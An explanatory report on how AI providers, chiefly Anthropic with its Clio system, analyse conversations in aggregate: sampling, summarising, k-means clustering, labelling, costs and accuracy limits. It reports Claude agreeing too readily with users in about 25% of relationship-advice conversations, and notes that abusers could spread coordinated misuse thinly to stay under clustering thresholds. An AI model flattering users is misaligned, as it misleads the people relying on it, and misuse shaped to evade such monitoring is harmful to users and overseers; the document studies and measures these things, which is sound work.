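# Privacy-preserving aggregate analysis of how AI models are used

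## What providers can see and why they study it in aggregate

Aggregate usage analysis means studying many conversations with an AI model together, so that people see patterns and counts instead of individual conversations. Companies that run large models use it to learn what people do with their products, to estimate how often a model behaves badly, and to find accounts used to abuse the service. In most current systems, a second AI model summarises or labels each conversation, software groups and counts the results, and analysts work from the groups.

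Suppose such a company wants to know whether more people are asking its model for medical advice than a year ago, and whether any of them come to harm. The first question can be answered by counting, and several companies have begun to do so. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that healthcare accounts for more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages and that one in four of its over 800 million regular users asks about it each week. Microsoft's *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) sorts more than 500,000 health conversations from a single month into 12 kinds of request. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that in about 6% of roughly 639,000 conversations with Claude, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Of those conversations, 27% concerned health, or about 1.6% of the sample. The 5% and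 1.6% figures are a poor basis for comparing the two companies' users, because OpenAI counted messages on a topic and Anthropic counted conversations in which someone wanted a recommendation. Neither figure shows a trend, because measuring one requires the same count, under the same definition, at two dates.

What people do after a conversation is harder to study, because the record ends with the conversation. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts do not show how people acted on the guidance they got. Some of the closest evidence comes from outside the companies. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their full conversation histories, and had a model from another company score the answers in 15,555 health conversations. About one in five conversations received a high-risk rating.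 They treat the ratings as measures of risk, not actual harm, because a model, not a clinician, assigned them.

### Parties, records and terms

A provider is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains a general-purpose model and serves it to users or to other businesses. A deployer is a business that builds a product on a provider's model and serves its own users, such as a clinic with a Claude-based assistant on its website. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Anthropic's system for clustering and summarising conversations, excludes business customers from its results, including everyone who reaches Claude through its programming interface. A medical question typed into the clinic's assistant would therefore not appear in its counts.

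A conversation record contains the transcript, which is the sequence of messages from the user, the model and any tools the model calls, along with details the user never typed. Even a simple free service can log many such details. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) released the time of each exchange, the user's country and state, a scrambled form of the internet address, and browser headers that give the browser version and preferred languages. A provider with registered users can also tell which conversations came from the same account. The record usually lacks anything the user asked another company's model, as well as the user's age, sex and state of health unless the user mentioned them.

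A single conversation may lack relevant information that the user shared in an earlier one. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella rescored the answers in their sample against a profile built from each user's earlier conversations, the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. For example, advice to fast carries little risk for a healthy adult but a serious risk for someone with an eating disorder, and the user may have mentioned the disorder only in a different conversation.

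Prevalence is the share of conversations, or of users, in which a behaviour occurs. These two shares can differ greatly. In the donated histories, about one in five conversations were high-risk, but between 51.6% and 61.7% of users, depending on the country, had received at least one high-risk answer.

Population-level risk is the total harm to all users and everyone they affect, including harm too small or scattered to show in one conversation. Anthropic found that Claude agreed too readily with the user in about 25% of conversations seeking relationship advice. One such reply may only confirm someone's low opinion of a partner, but millions of them might change how people treat each other, including partners who never used the model. The risk depends on how common these replies are, how many people are exposed to them, how severe each case is and how third parties are affected. Conversation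 records contain much less information about the last three than about the first.

### Four obstacles to reading the records

Tamkin and colleagues name four obstacles that keep a provider from making full use of its records. The first is privacy, since people tell these systems things they might tell a doctor or a lawyer, and businesses share confidential material. Anthropic found personal questions about medication doses, immigration and credit card debt, among other topics, some from people who said they could not get or afford a professional. The second is the burden on human reviewers, whose work is repetitive and sometimes distressing. The third is commercial secrecy, since a breakdown of what customers do is useful to a competitor. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had already complained in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) that companies with vast stores of user queries often withhold them for competitive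 reasons.

The last obstacle is scale. OpenAI says ChatGPT receives billions of messages a week about healthcare alone. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each message could read 14,400 in a forty-hour week, so reading one billion messages in a week would take about 70,000 reviewers.

Human reviewers could handle the scale by reading a sample. If 6% of conversations were of a certain kind, someone who read 1,000 chosen at random could estimate that share to within about 1.5 percentage points either way. But the sample would almost certainly miss something that happens in one conversation in 100,000, along with most traces of a scheme spread thinly over many accounts. Reading a sample also does not protect the privacy of the people whose conversations are in it.

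Having a model read the conversations eases most of these problems. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, and analysts can study the results without reading the conversations themselves. Anonymizing a table of popular uses makes it no less informative to a rival, so commercial secrecy remains a problem, and the public sees only what the provider decides to release.

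### Looking for known problems and finding unknown ones

Most safety checks are top-down, in that someone lists the behaviours to worry about and then tests for each. Before release, these checks include benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful output. After release, providers run classifiers, which are models that assign each conversation to one of a set of predefined categories. Top-down checks give definite answers, but only about behaviours someone thought to check for.

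Bottom-up discovery begins with the conversations. Clio has a model answer a question about each one (usually what the user wanted), groups answers with similar meanings into clusters, and gives each cluster a title and description. An analyst can then notice a cluster that nobody was looking for. In 2024, one such cluster contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a check of each one separately would have passed them all. Investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the company's plain-language account of the system, reports that Anthropic removed the network.

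Analysts often combine the two approaches. Before the 2024 US elections, Tamkin and colleagues used Claude as a top-down filter to find conversations about American politics and voting, then clustered the results. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaign work that its policies forbid, such as writing campaign material. At Microsoft, a broad survey of traffic led to a narrower one. Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah explain in *Health Check* that they did their health study because a 2025 usage report had shown that health was the most common topic on phones.

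Bottom-up discovery has limits too. A single case of extreme misuse does not form a cluster, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. Clio is therefore the wrong tool for finding one user with a very dangerous project.

### Surveys and public conversation datasets

Before providers published counts from their own records, surveys were one of the main sources available to outsiders. *OpenAI suggests ChatGPT play doctor* (Bove, 2026) reports an OpenAI survey in which three in five Americans said they had recently used AI tools for health questions. Survey researchers can reach people who do not use a given product, and can ask why someone turned to a model and what they did afterwards. But the answers depend on memory and candour, and "recently used" covers both a single question and a daily habit. Surveys and providers' records work better together,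 and OpenAI's health report drew on both an analysis of anonymised conversations and a survey of users, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026).

The other source was the public dataset. To build LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues ran a free website where visitors could try 25 models, and they collected a million conversations from about 210,000 IP addresses between April and August 2023. For WildChat, Zhao and colleagues offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed twice to have their chats published. They collected just over a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses between April 2023 and May 2024. The main advantage of these collections over anything a provider publishes is still that anyone can read the transcripts.

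However, the users in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat are unusual. Zheng and colleagues describe most LMSYS-Chat-1M users as hobbyists and researchers testing the latest models, and nearly half the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, a small open model. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions, with hostile and explicit prompts concentrated near the start. WildChat's users probably came largely from the technology world, and they didn't need an account, which may have attracted people with something to hide. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat and 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, compared with 0.16% in ShareGPT, another public collection of chatbot conversations.

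Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to compare WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M with Claude's own traffic. Coding was common in all three. WildChat also had a large block of requests for prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and LMSYS-Chat-1M had many more attempts to test a model's limits than Claude's traffic did. A harm rate taken from either dataset would therefore be a poor estimate of the rate among ordinary users.

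Later data have not solved the problem. A larger release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only the part before September 2024 because the later months contain huge spikes of activity that does not look like conversation. The paper can link conversations to a user only through scrambled internet addresses, so it presents its user-level results with caution.

An early version of the method came from work on the public datasets. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues took prompts from 100,000 English conversations, grouped them by meaning into 20 clusters, and asked GPT-4 to summarise each cluster's topic. They warned that some clusters were full of near-identical prompts, possibly submitted by scripts, and that the results might not reflect how people generally use models.

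### What providers publish, and two ways of running the analysis

Providers now publish three kinds of document based on their records. A usage study describes what people do with a model, as Microsoft's health study does. A prevalence estimate gives a rate for one defined behaviour, such as 25% for excessive agreement in relationship advice. In a threat-disruption report, a provider describes misuse that it detected and stopped, usually as a set of cases. One publication can combine these, and readers can easily mistake the size of a cluster in a usage study for a prevalence estimate. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns against this mistake because two runs of Clio on the same conversations produce different clusters. It recommends classifiers for measuring prevalence and clusters for understanding what each category contains.

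Clio can run under two sets of rules. In a research run, analysts see only anonymous aggregates. Clio discards any cluster that falls below a minimum number of accounts or conversations, called the aggregation threshold, and a model checks the descriptions of the remaining clusters for private details. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* states that employees cannot access raw conversations in this mode. These filters carry no formal guarantee like that of differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can change what is published.

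In a safety run, Anthropic drops the threshold and the check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. The threshold would otherwise protect small groups of abusers as well as small groups of ordinary users. Safety runs also cover some of the business traffic that published studies leave out. In the misuse cases that Tamkin and colleagues describe, designated staff reviewed each suspicious cluster, and the company took no automatic action based on clusters alone. Assurances that nobody can look up an individual apply only to research runs. Even then, if a research run turns up violations of Anthropic's rules, the company passes the aggregated data to its safety team, according to its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*.

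### Development from 2024 to 2026

- **May 2024:** OpenAI publishes an early threat-disruption report, by Ben Nimmo, on covert influence operations.
- **October 2024:** Anthropic uses Clio to watch for unforeseen harms after releasing a version of Claude that can operate a computer.
- **December 2024:** Tamkin and colleagues describe Clio publicly.
- **2025:** Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues publish a large study of ChatGPT use.
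- **January 2026:** OpenAI releases its figures on healthcare questions.
- **March 2026:** Costa-Gomes and colleagues publish Microsoft's study of health conversations.
- **April 2026:** Anthropic reports how often Claude agrees too readily when people ask for personal guidance.
- **August 2026:** Anthropic, which has renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights", reports on a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies of Claude conversations.
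- **October 2026:** Roy Chowdhury and Garimella publish their safety ratings of donated ChatGPT histories, obtained without the provider's help.

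## How conversations are turned into named clusters

Clio takes in raw transcripts and produces a tree of titled clusters, with the number of conversations in each. Tamkin and colleagues published the prompts and most of the settings, so a reader can follow a single conversation through the process. In one of their examples, from WildChat, a user typed "how can solve gpu consume when use trainer.train for finetuning llm". The user was fine-tuning a language model, which means training an existing model further, and the job was using too much of the graphics processor (GPU).

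### Sampling and filtering

Clio first samples conversations in one of two ways. It can pick conversations at random, so that a long one is as likely to be chosen as a short one. Or it can pick Claude's individual replies at random and keep the conversation that each reply came from, up to the latest reply drawn. The second method makes a conversation with forty replies far more likely to enter the sample than a conversation with one. Anthropic used the first method for its general survey of Claude.ai in October 2024 and the second for its comparison of languages, so the language results give more weight to long conversations.

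An analyst can also narrow the input. Sometimes a text search is enough. Otherwise, a small model answers a yes-or-no question about each conversation, and Clio keeps those that get a "yes". In the runs before the 2024 US elections, the question was whether a conversation related to US politics or voting "even if only loosely". A question this broad lets in many harmless conversations, such as requests to explain how the political system works, but these tend to form their own clusters.

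### Extracting facets

A facet is a question answered about every conversation. Ordinary software can work out some facets, such as the number of turns. For the rest, a model reads the transcript and gives a category (the language, for instance), a number (how concerning the conversation is, from 1 to 5) or a sentence or two of free text. Clio tallies the categories and numbers. It has to cluster the free-text answers because hardly any two have the same wording.

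For the GPU conversation, the question was "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" In 2024, Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, answered it. Anthropic's prompt specifies an answer of at most two sentences, in English whatever the language of the conversation, and without names or other proper nouns. It also supplies the opening words ("The user's overall request for the assistant is to"), so every summary has the same form. The summary describes a request for code or guidance on reducing GPU consumption while fine-tuning a large language model. It corrects the grammar, spells out "llm" and drops the name of the function. Summaries do not always omit proper nouns, and the one for another WildChat conversation includes the name Minecraft.

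The clustering steps use only the summary, so a detail missing from it cannot affect which cluster the conversation is put in. The question that the summary answers also determines which conversations count as similar. A curt request for help with a GPU and a polite one will get nearly the same summary if the question is about the topic, but if it is about the user's prompting style, the curt request may be closer to a curt request for a recipe. Anthropic warns that a badly phrased question can lead to categories that misrepresent the conversations in them.

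### Embeddings and k-means

To compare summaries by meaning, Clio converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates. It uses a publicly available model, all-mpnet-base-v2, which produces 768 numbers for each summary. The model's developers trained it on more than a billion pairs of texts so that texts with related meanings get nearby coordinates. The individual numbers have no readable meaning, and only the distances between embeddings matter. A summary about running out of memory while training a neural network should be close to the GPU summary even if the two share few words, while a request for birthday party ideas should be far away.

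An algorithm called k-means then divides the points into k clusters, where k is a number that the analyst sets beforehand. Each cluster has a centre, which is the average of its points, and the algorithm tries to make the following sum as small as possible:

$$J = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \; \sum_{x_i \in C_j} \lVert x_i - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of summary $i$, $C_j$ is the set of points in cluster $j$, and $\mu_j$ is the centre of that cluster. Each term in the sum is the squared straight-line distance from a point to its centre, so $J$ is small when the points in each cluster lie close together. The standard procedure, due to Stuart Lloyd, starts with $k$ provisional centres. It repeatedly assigns every point to the nearest centre, then moves each centre to the average of the points assigned to it. Neither step can increase $J$, so the procedure eventually converges.

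For example, suppose four points lie on a line at 1, 2, 6 and 7, with k = 2 and provisional centres at 1 and 2. In the first round, the point at 1 joins the first centre and the other three join the second, which moves to their average, 5. J is now 14. The point at 2 is now closer to the first centre, so it switches. The centres move to 1.5 and 6.5, J falls to 1, and nothing changes after that. With thousands of clusters in 768 dimensions, the procedure may settle on a grouping that is good but not the best, and different starting centres can lead to different clusters.

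J doesn't help in choosing k, because its lowest possible value falls as k rises and reaches zero when every summary has its own cluster. Tamkin and colleagues adjust k to the size of the dataset, and it can reach many thousands. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues sorted prompts from 100,000 conversations into 20 clusters, which held 5,000 each on average. The cost estimate for Clio assumes 1,000 clusters for the same number of conversations, or 100 in each on average. With 20 clusters, the GPU question would probably be grouped with programming questions of every kind, while 1,000 clusters could include one about building language models.

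A large k also makes a small spam campaign more likely to stand out from ordinary marketing requests. But k can't be too large in a research run, because very small clusters fall below the aggregation threshold. Anthropic keeps its exact values of k secret because they would help an abuser work out how much coordinated activity could avoid forming a distinct cluster.

Tamkin and colleagues describe conversations as a "continuous manifold", meaning that one type shades into the next without gaps. Next to the GPU question are questions about speeding up training, then about renting processors, then about which graphics card to buy, and eventually about graphics cards for games. K-means divides this series even though it has no obvious boundaries, so the clusters do not correspond to separate groups in the data. The researchers tried other clustering methods and found that k-means worked "surprisingly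 well" for marking out neighbourhoods in this kind of space.

Two very similar conversations can end up in different clusters. A conversation about two subjects goes into only one cluster, and Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic. Small differences in how Claude phrases its summaries can also split one topic across several clusters.

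### Giving each cluster a title

After k-means, each cluster is a list of summaries without a name. Clio names it using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model than the one that wrote the summaries. Clio gives the model 50 summaries drawn at random from the cluster, along with the 50 summaries from other clusters that lie closest to its centre. The model then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words, which should fit the first 50 and distinguish them from the second 50. Without the contrasting examples, dozens of neighbouring clusters might get a name like "Help with machine learning".

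The GPU conversation's cluster was named "Provide technical guidance on large language model development and implementation". Fifty summaries are half of a cluster of 100 but only 1% of a cluster of 5,000, so a minor topic in a very large cluster may not affect the cluster's name.

### Building the hierarchy and the map

A thousand titles are still too many to take in at once, so Clio groups them under broader ones. It builds each new level as follows:

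1. The embedding model converts every cluster's name and description into coordinates, and k-means sorts the clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40. This step is necessary because the full list may be too long for Claude to read in one go.
2. Claude reads the clusters in each neighbourhood, plus the nearest ones outside it, and proposes broader categories.
3. Claude merges proposals from different neighbourhoods that overlap.
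4. Claude assigns each cluster to the category that fits best. Clio shuffles the list of categories each time so that their order does not bias the choice.
5. Claude renames each category to suit the clusters that it actually received.

The number of categories shrinks by the same ratio from each level to the next. If there are L levels, with $n_{\text{base}}$ clusters at the bottom and $n_{\text{top}}$ at the top, the ratio is

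$$\frac{n_l}{n_{l-1}} = \left(\frac{n_{\text{top}}}{n_{\text{base}}}\right)^{1/(L-1)}$$

For three levels with 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 at the top, the ratio between successive levels is the square root of 1/100, or 1/10, so the middle level has about 100 clusters. The prompts let Claude create up to 50% more or fewer clusters than the target. Tamkin and colleagues also tried standard algorithms that build a tree from distances alone, but preferred Claude's results.

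Above the bottom level, Claude works from cluster titles and descriptions without seeing the conversations, so a series of reasonable choices can put a conversation under a heading that hardly describes it. In the WildChat run, the cluster with the GPU question went into a middle category called "Implement and explain machine learning algorithms and models", which went into a top category called "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". The same top category contains a philosophical question about things that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real". A user's question about why their crew in a Roblox game would want to play ranked matches while the best crews were online ended up under "Create and analyze diverse media content and entertainment". It therefore helps to check the clusters below a top-level category before quoting its percentage.

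Analysts can browse the result as a tree or as a two-dimensional map. Clio draws the map with UMAP, which reduces the 768 coordinates to two while trying to keep neighbouring points close together. Clio does not use the map to form the clusters. Analysts can colour the map by another facet, such as the share of conversations in Spanish or the share in which Claude refused, and can see how a cluster's make-up has changed over time.

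### What a run costs

Analyzing 100,000 conversations costs an estimated $48.81 at 2024 prices, of which $45.00 is for extracting one facet, $3.75 for titling the clusters and 6 cents for building the hierarchy. Facet extraction costs the most because it is the only one of these steps in which a model reads whole conversations. The estimate assumes an average of 1,000 tokens per conversation (a token is a word or part of a word) and a 300-token prompt, so Claude 3 Haiku reads 130 million tokens in total.

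The two smaller figures look too low. The estimate is based on 1,000 input tokens for titling each cluster, but 100 summaries at the assumed length of 100 tokens come to 10,000. Correcting this would raise the cost of titling to about $31 and the total to about $76. The hierarchy figure is based on only 18 input tokens per bottom-level cluster, far fewer than a single assignment prompt contains. Even so, a run would cost only around a tenth of a cent per conversation.

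Longer conversations would affect the cost more. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) describes a shift from chats to long sessions in which Claude works through a task largely by itself. At the 2024 prices, summarising a session of 100,000 tokens would cost about 56 times as much as summarising the average conversation in the estimate.

### Earlier tools and open versions

Tamkin and colleagues do not present the underlying techniques as new, and cite three earlier systems that group texts and summarise the groups: LLooM, which Michelle Lam and colleagues built to find high-level concepts in unstructured text; TnT-LLM, a text-mining system by Mengting Wan and colleagues; and software from the company Nomic. Clio differs from these general text systems mainly in working on a provider's private traffic, which is why it has privacy filters between the transcripts and the analyst.

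Others have since adapted the design. *Kura*, an open-source library inspired by Clio, lets a deployer cluster its own users' chats. Its documentation is written for product teams and gives the example that most of a company's support tickets might come from a few confusing features. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on Clio's privacy protections, leaves out the hierarchy because the hierarchy mainly enriches the interface and analysts can already see the bottom-level clusters.

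### First findings and the Economic Index

Anthropic's first large survey covered one million conversations on the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai between 17 and 24 October 2024. Tamkin and colleagues reported that the largest top-level category was web and mobile app development, with 10.4% of conversations. The ten largest categories together made up about 61%. Below them were thousands of small clusters, including dream interpretation, crossword hints, disaster preparedness and counting the r's in "strawberry".

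To compare languages, Anthropic used about 2.3 million conversations from October and November 2024. It divided a language's share of each cluster by that language's share of the whole sample. A cluster about writing crime and mystery fiction scored 4.4 for Chinese, so if Chinese made up 5% of the sample, it would make up 22% of that cluster. Discussions of ageing populations and care for the elderly were unusually common in Japanese and Chinese. These ratios don't measure how popular a topic is overall. They also depend on where the cluster boundaries fall, since another cluster on much the same subject might have a different mix of languages.

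Anthropic's *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) used Clio to match more than four million Claude.ai conversations to the tasks that make up occupations in the United States. Software development and writing accounted for nearly half of all use, and people used AI for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36% of occupations. In 57% of use, people seemed to be learning from Claude or working on something with it, while in the other 43% they handed over a task with little further involvement.

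This was the start of the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of Claude across the economy. Later editions added data missing from the 2024 results. One edition covered business customers who use Claude through its API, and 77% of their use followed the handing-over pattern, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai. Clio did not support analysis by geography in 2024, but the Index now breaks down use by country. In Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), the top 20 countries account for 48% of per-capita usage, up from 45% in the previous edition.

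The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* (2026) gives the main task figures from that March report. The table lists them alongside figures from the 2024 survey and the June 2026 report, which sorted conversations by what Claude produced. The June figures cover ordinary chats and Cowork, an Anthropic product for longer tasks.

| Data from | What Anthropic counted | Main results | Source |
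|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Clusters of tasks, Claude.ai | App development 10.4%, content creation and communication 9.2%, academic research and writing 7.2%, education and career development 7.1% | Tamkin and colleagues |
| February 2026 | Occupational tasks, Claude.ai | Coding 35%; the ten most common tasks together 19% | The Decoder |
| Spring 2026 | Type of output, chat and Cowork | Explanations 17%, documents and reports 15%, guidance 11% | Anthropic |

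The table does not show that coding has grown, because the two figures rely on different kinds of categories. In 2024 Claude created the categories from the sample, and coding was spread over several of them, possibly including some outside the top ten. The February 2026 figure uses an existing, fixed list of tasks, which makes it easier to compare editions of the Index. Anthropic (2026) found more than 3,000 work tasks in its data from November 2025, with the ten most common making up 24% of conversations. By February their share had fallen to 19%, as people asked more about sports, home maintenance and which products to buy.

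The sampling dates also affect the figures. Before June 2026, each edition of the Index used a seven-day sample. Anthropic now samples some conversations every day and finds that personal use rises from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May, so a sample from that week alone would have greatly overstated how often people ask Claude about tax.

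## How accurate the clusters and their labels are

Clio's percentages depend on a model's judgement of what each conversation was about, and on how the conversations are grouped and the groups are named. Tamkin and colleagues tested these steps in 2024, with mostly good results, but nearly all their tests were about topics. Researchers have since used Clio to study how Claude behaves and how its users feel, and in August 2026 Anthropic published guidance on the mistakes that can occur when studying such questions.

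### The 2024 tests

Reviewers read 200 conversations alongside Claude's summaries of them. Half were chosen at random from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, and Anthropic's safety tools had flagged the other half as potentially harmful. Tamkin and colleagues report that 96% of the summaries were accurate. Because only 100 of the conversations were random, the true figure for ordinary traffic could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. Most errors occurred in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones.

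The reviewers also checked 5,904 cluster assignments in 183 clusters. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. Many of these errors were subtle. For example, a cluster about business case studies included a request to analyse a stock. When a cluster of flagged conversations had a wrong title, the title usually described the type of harm too vaguely.

Checking each step separately can miss errors that build up across steps, because a conversation with a wrong summary may still fit its cluster. To test the whole process, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write conversations on known topics. They drew up 20 ordinary categories, such as financial planning, and 18 concerning ones, such as questions about making illegal drugs. Claude divided each category into narrower subjects, wrote opening messages of varying length and tone in 15 languages, and then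 continued each conversation as if a real user had started it.

Clio summarised and clustered these conversations without knowing their original categories. Claude then matched each cluster to one of those categories. For ordinary topics, 94% of conversations ended up in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing, and accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. Accuracy fell to 84% for concerning topics. The researchers attribute the drop partly to overlapping categories and partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which also made the test conversations worse.

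| Step | Material | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, flagged or concerning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation summaries | 200 real conversations | 93% | 98% |
| Cluster titles | 183 clusters | 99% | 96% |
| Titles of higher-level categories | 183 categories | 95% | 99% |
| Whole process, with the true categories supplied | 19,476 ordinary and 19,488 concerning synthetic conversations | 94% | 84% |

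The synthetic test was easier than a real run. Claude wrote each conversation to fit one narrow subject, whereas real users change the subject. Clio also normally generates its own top-level categories, but in this test it was given the correct list. When Tamkin and colleagues let Clio generate the categories, they compared them with the true ones but gave no overall accuracy figure. Most of the categories were sensible, but Clio put many questions about geopolitics into one called "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

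### Judgements that nobody validated

The accuracy figures apply to facets that describe a conversation's topic. Anthropic notes in its August 2026 guidance that the 2024 tests did not validate facets in which Claude judges a model's behaviour or a user's emotional state, and asks researchers not to cite the published figures to support such facets. These judgements are harder than identifying a topic, because two careful readers who agree that a conversation is about a tax return might still disagree about whether the user was frustrated.

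The 2024 tests did cover one judgement, the score from 1 to 5 for how concerning a conversation is. Claude's and the reviewers' scores for the same 200 conversations had a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 means an identical order. This is good evidence that Claude can tell more worrying conversations from less worrying ones. It is little evidence that the scores themselves are accurate, because the correlation would be the same if Claude had rated every conversation one point too high. Half the sample was flagged conversations, so it probably contained more clear contrasts than ordinary traffic does.

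### How a question can manufacture a problem

If a facet requires a judgement about every conversation, Claude will make one even with almost no evidence. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a facet for the user's attitude to running, judged from anything in the conversation that reveals their preferences. If someone asks for book recommendations, Claude might conclude that they dislike running because they seem to prefer sitting still.

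The same thing can happen with a question about harm. Suppose an analyst has 10,000 conversations, 200 of which contain a real mistake by Claude, and writes the facet "What mistake did the assistant make in this conversation?" In one conversation, someone asks how long to boil an egg and gets a correct answer. The question implies that there was a mistake, so Claude answers that the assistant failed to ask how big the egg was. Claude could make the same complaint about thousands of other short, correct answers. If 1,500 of these complaints form a cluster, it might be titled "Fails to gather essential information before answering", and the analyst would appear to have found a serious fault in 15% of conversations. The later steps cannot correct this because they use only the summaries, and all 1,500 describe a failure.

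One repair is to add an opt-out, such as "If there was no mistake, answer 'nothing notable'." The egg conversation then joins a large group with no problem to report. Another is to ask first whether the assistant made a mistake that could matter to the user, and to cluster only the conversations that get a "yes". But if this filter wrongly lets through 3% of the 9,800 sound conversations, those 294 will outnumber the 200 with real mistakes, so it is safer to include an opt-out even after filtering.

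Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, used both repairs in a study of about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations. Claude first decided whether each conversation contained any friction between the user and the model, and 49.7% did. Only those conversations were then analyzed for what had gone wrong, and "No friction detected" was still an allowed answer. These precautions make the analysis less likely to report a breakdown in a conversation that went smoothly. But the 49.7% reflects a broad filter, which counts misunderstandings, unmet expectations and repeated requests for clarification.

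Opt-outs and filters also change what a percentage refers to. Shao and colleagues rated 56% of tasks as "consequential" or higher, meaning, for example, that a mistake would affect other people or be hard to undo. They excluded the 34% of conversations that had no task to rate, so the share of all conversations is about 37%. But Anthropic (2026) described the result as over half of Claude conversations. Shao and colleagues also wrote in their abstract that Claude actively taught the user in 67% of conversations, but that figure covers only conversations in which the user was trying to learn something. Across the whole sample, it is 47%.

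### Labels that assume the worst

A cluster can get an alarming title even when the question is well designed. Anthropic warns that cluster descriptions sometimes overstate safety problems. For example, ordinary legal guidance may be labeled "uncredentialed legal advice", agreeing with the user "uncritical sycophancy", and a correct answer given without hedging "overconfidence".

Some of this comes from Clio's own prompts. The prompt for summarising conversations includes an instruction to be specific about potentially harmful material, and the one for naming clusters includes an instruction not to hesitate to describe harmful topics. The prompts for building the hierarchy go further, with the line "clusters that clearly describe harmful behavior are slightly preferred". Anthropic adds that Claude tends to name a problem when asked to describe harms, even if the problem is minor. A small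 bias at each step can add up, so that a cluster's title describes its worst conversations better than its typical ones.

These instructions make sense in a safety run. An investigator who opens a harmless cluster with an alarming title loses a few minutes, but a bland title could lead them to miss a real scheme. In a research run, nobody can open the cluster to check it, so readers may take the title as a finding.

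### Small changes in wording and design

Shao and colleagues also classified how politely people addressed Claude, and found that 81.5% were blunt and 11.6% neutral. Their prompt defined blunt users as those who make bare requests with no softening language, and neutral users as those who are matter-of-fact and leave out the usual markers of politeness. A message like "convert this to a table" fits both definitions, so a slight change to either definition could move a large share of users from one category to the other.

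The wording of a prompt can change how a model labels text. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that restructuring a prompt's clauses while keeping its meaning moved the results by 8 to 28 percentage points, while replacing words with synonyms made little difference. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), the share of texts that one model labelled as opposing abortion ranged from 37.1% to 53.9% depending on the prompt. The correct share was 67.5% according to the reference labels, so even averaging over the prompts would have given a figure that was much too low.

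A model's labels can change with the format of the task, even when the definitions stay the same. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. They changed only the format, such as whether a model saw one tweet or six at a time and whether it had to state its confidence. When they repeated the same setup, the labels agreed closely, with a median kappa of 0.91 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). When they kept the model but changed the format, the median fell to 0.76. Across all combinations of model and format, the estimated share of tweets containing hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%.

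Reiter and colleagues did not test Claude, and hate speech is harder to define than most conversation topics, so wording may affect Clio's results less. A larger sample would reduce random error but not any bias from the question's wording. A better check is to run two or more reasonable versions of the question on the same conversations and publish the range of answers.

### Different clusters from the same conversations

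Clio's results can also change between runs that ask the same question. In 2024, Clio's models wrote both the summaries and the titles with some randomness, and each title was based on a random sample of summaries. A topic that forms one cluster of 900 conversations in one run might form three clusters of 300 in the next, and so rank much lower in a list of the largest clusters. A published cluster may also combine unrelated activities, because Anthropic merges some clusters that are too small to meet the aggregation threshold.

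Clusters vary more between runs on some datasets than on others. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (2025) describes a different clustering system that gave very stable results over repeated runs on most of the datasets tested. The two exceptions could each be divided in more than one sensible way. Insurance conversations could be grouped by underwriting task or type of business, and coding conversations by type of question or programming language. A facet that specifies which division the analyst wants might reduce this kind of instability.

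*Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026), which measures how consistently models analyse customer feedback, points out that a repeatable result can still contain a systematic error. For example, the question about Claude's mistakes might well produce the same cluster of failures that never happened every time it is run.

Clio puts each conversation in only one cluster, which causes another consistent error when a conversation covers several topics. Anthropic estimates that roughly 10% do, so a sample of 250,000 would contain about 25,000 conversations with at least one topic missing from the counts. If people tend to raise some subjects in passing, such as a health worry at the end of a work session, Clio will undercount those subjects in every run.

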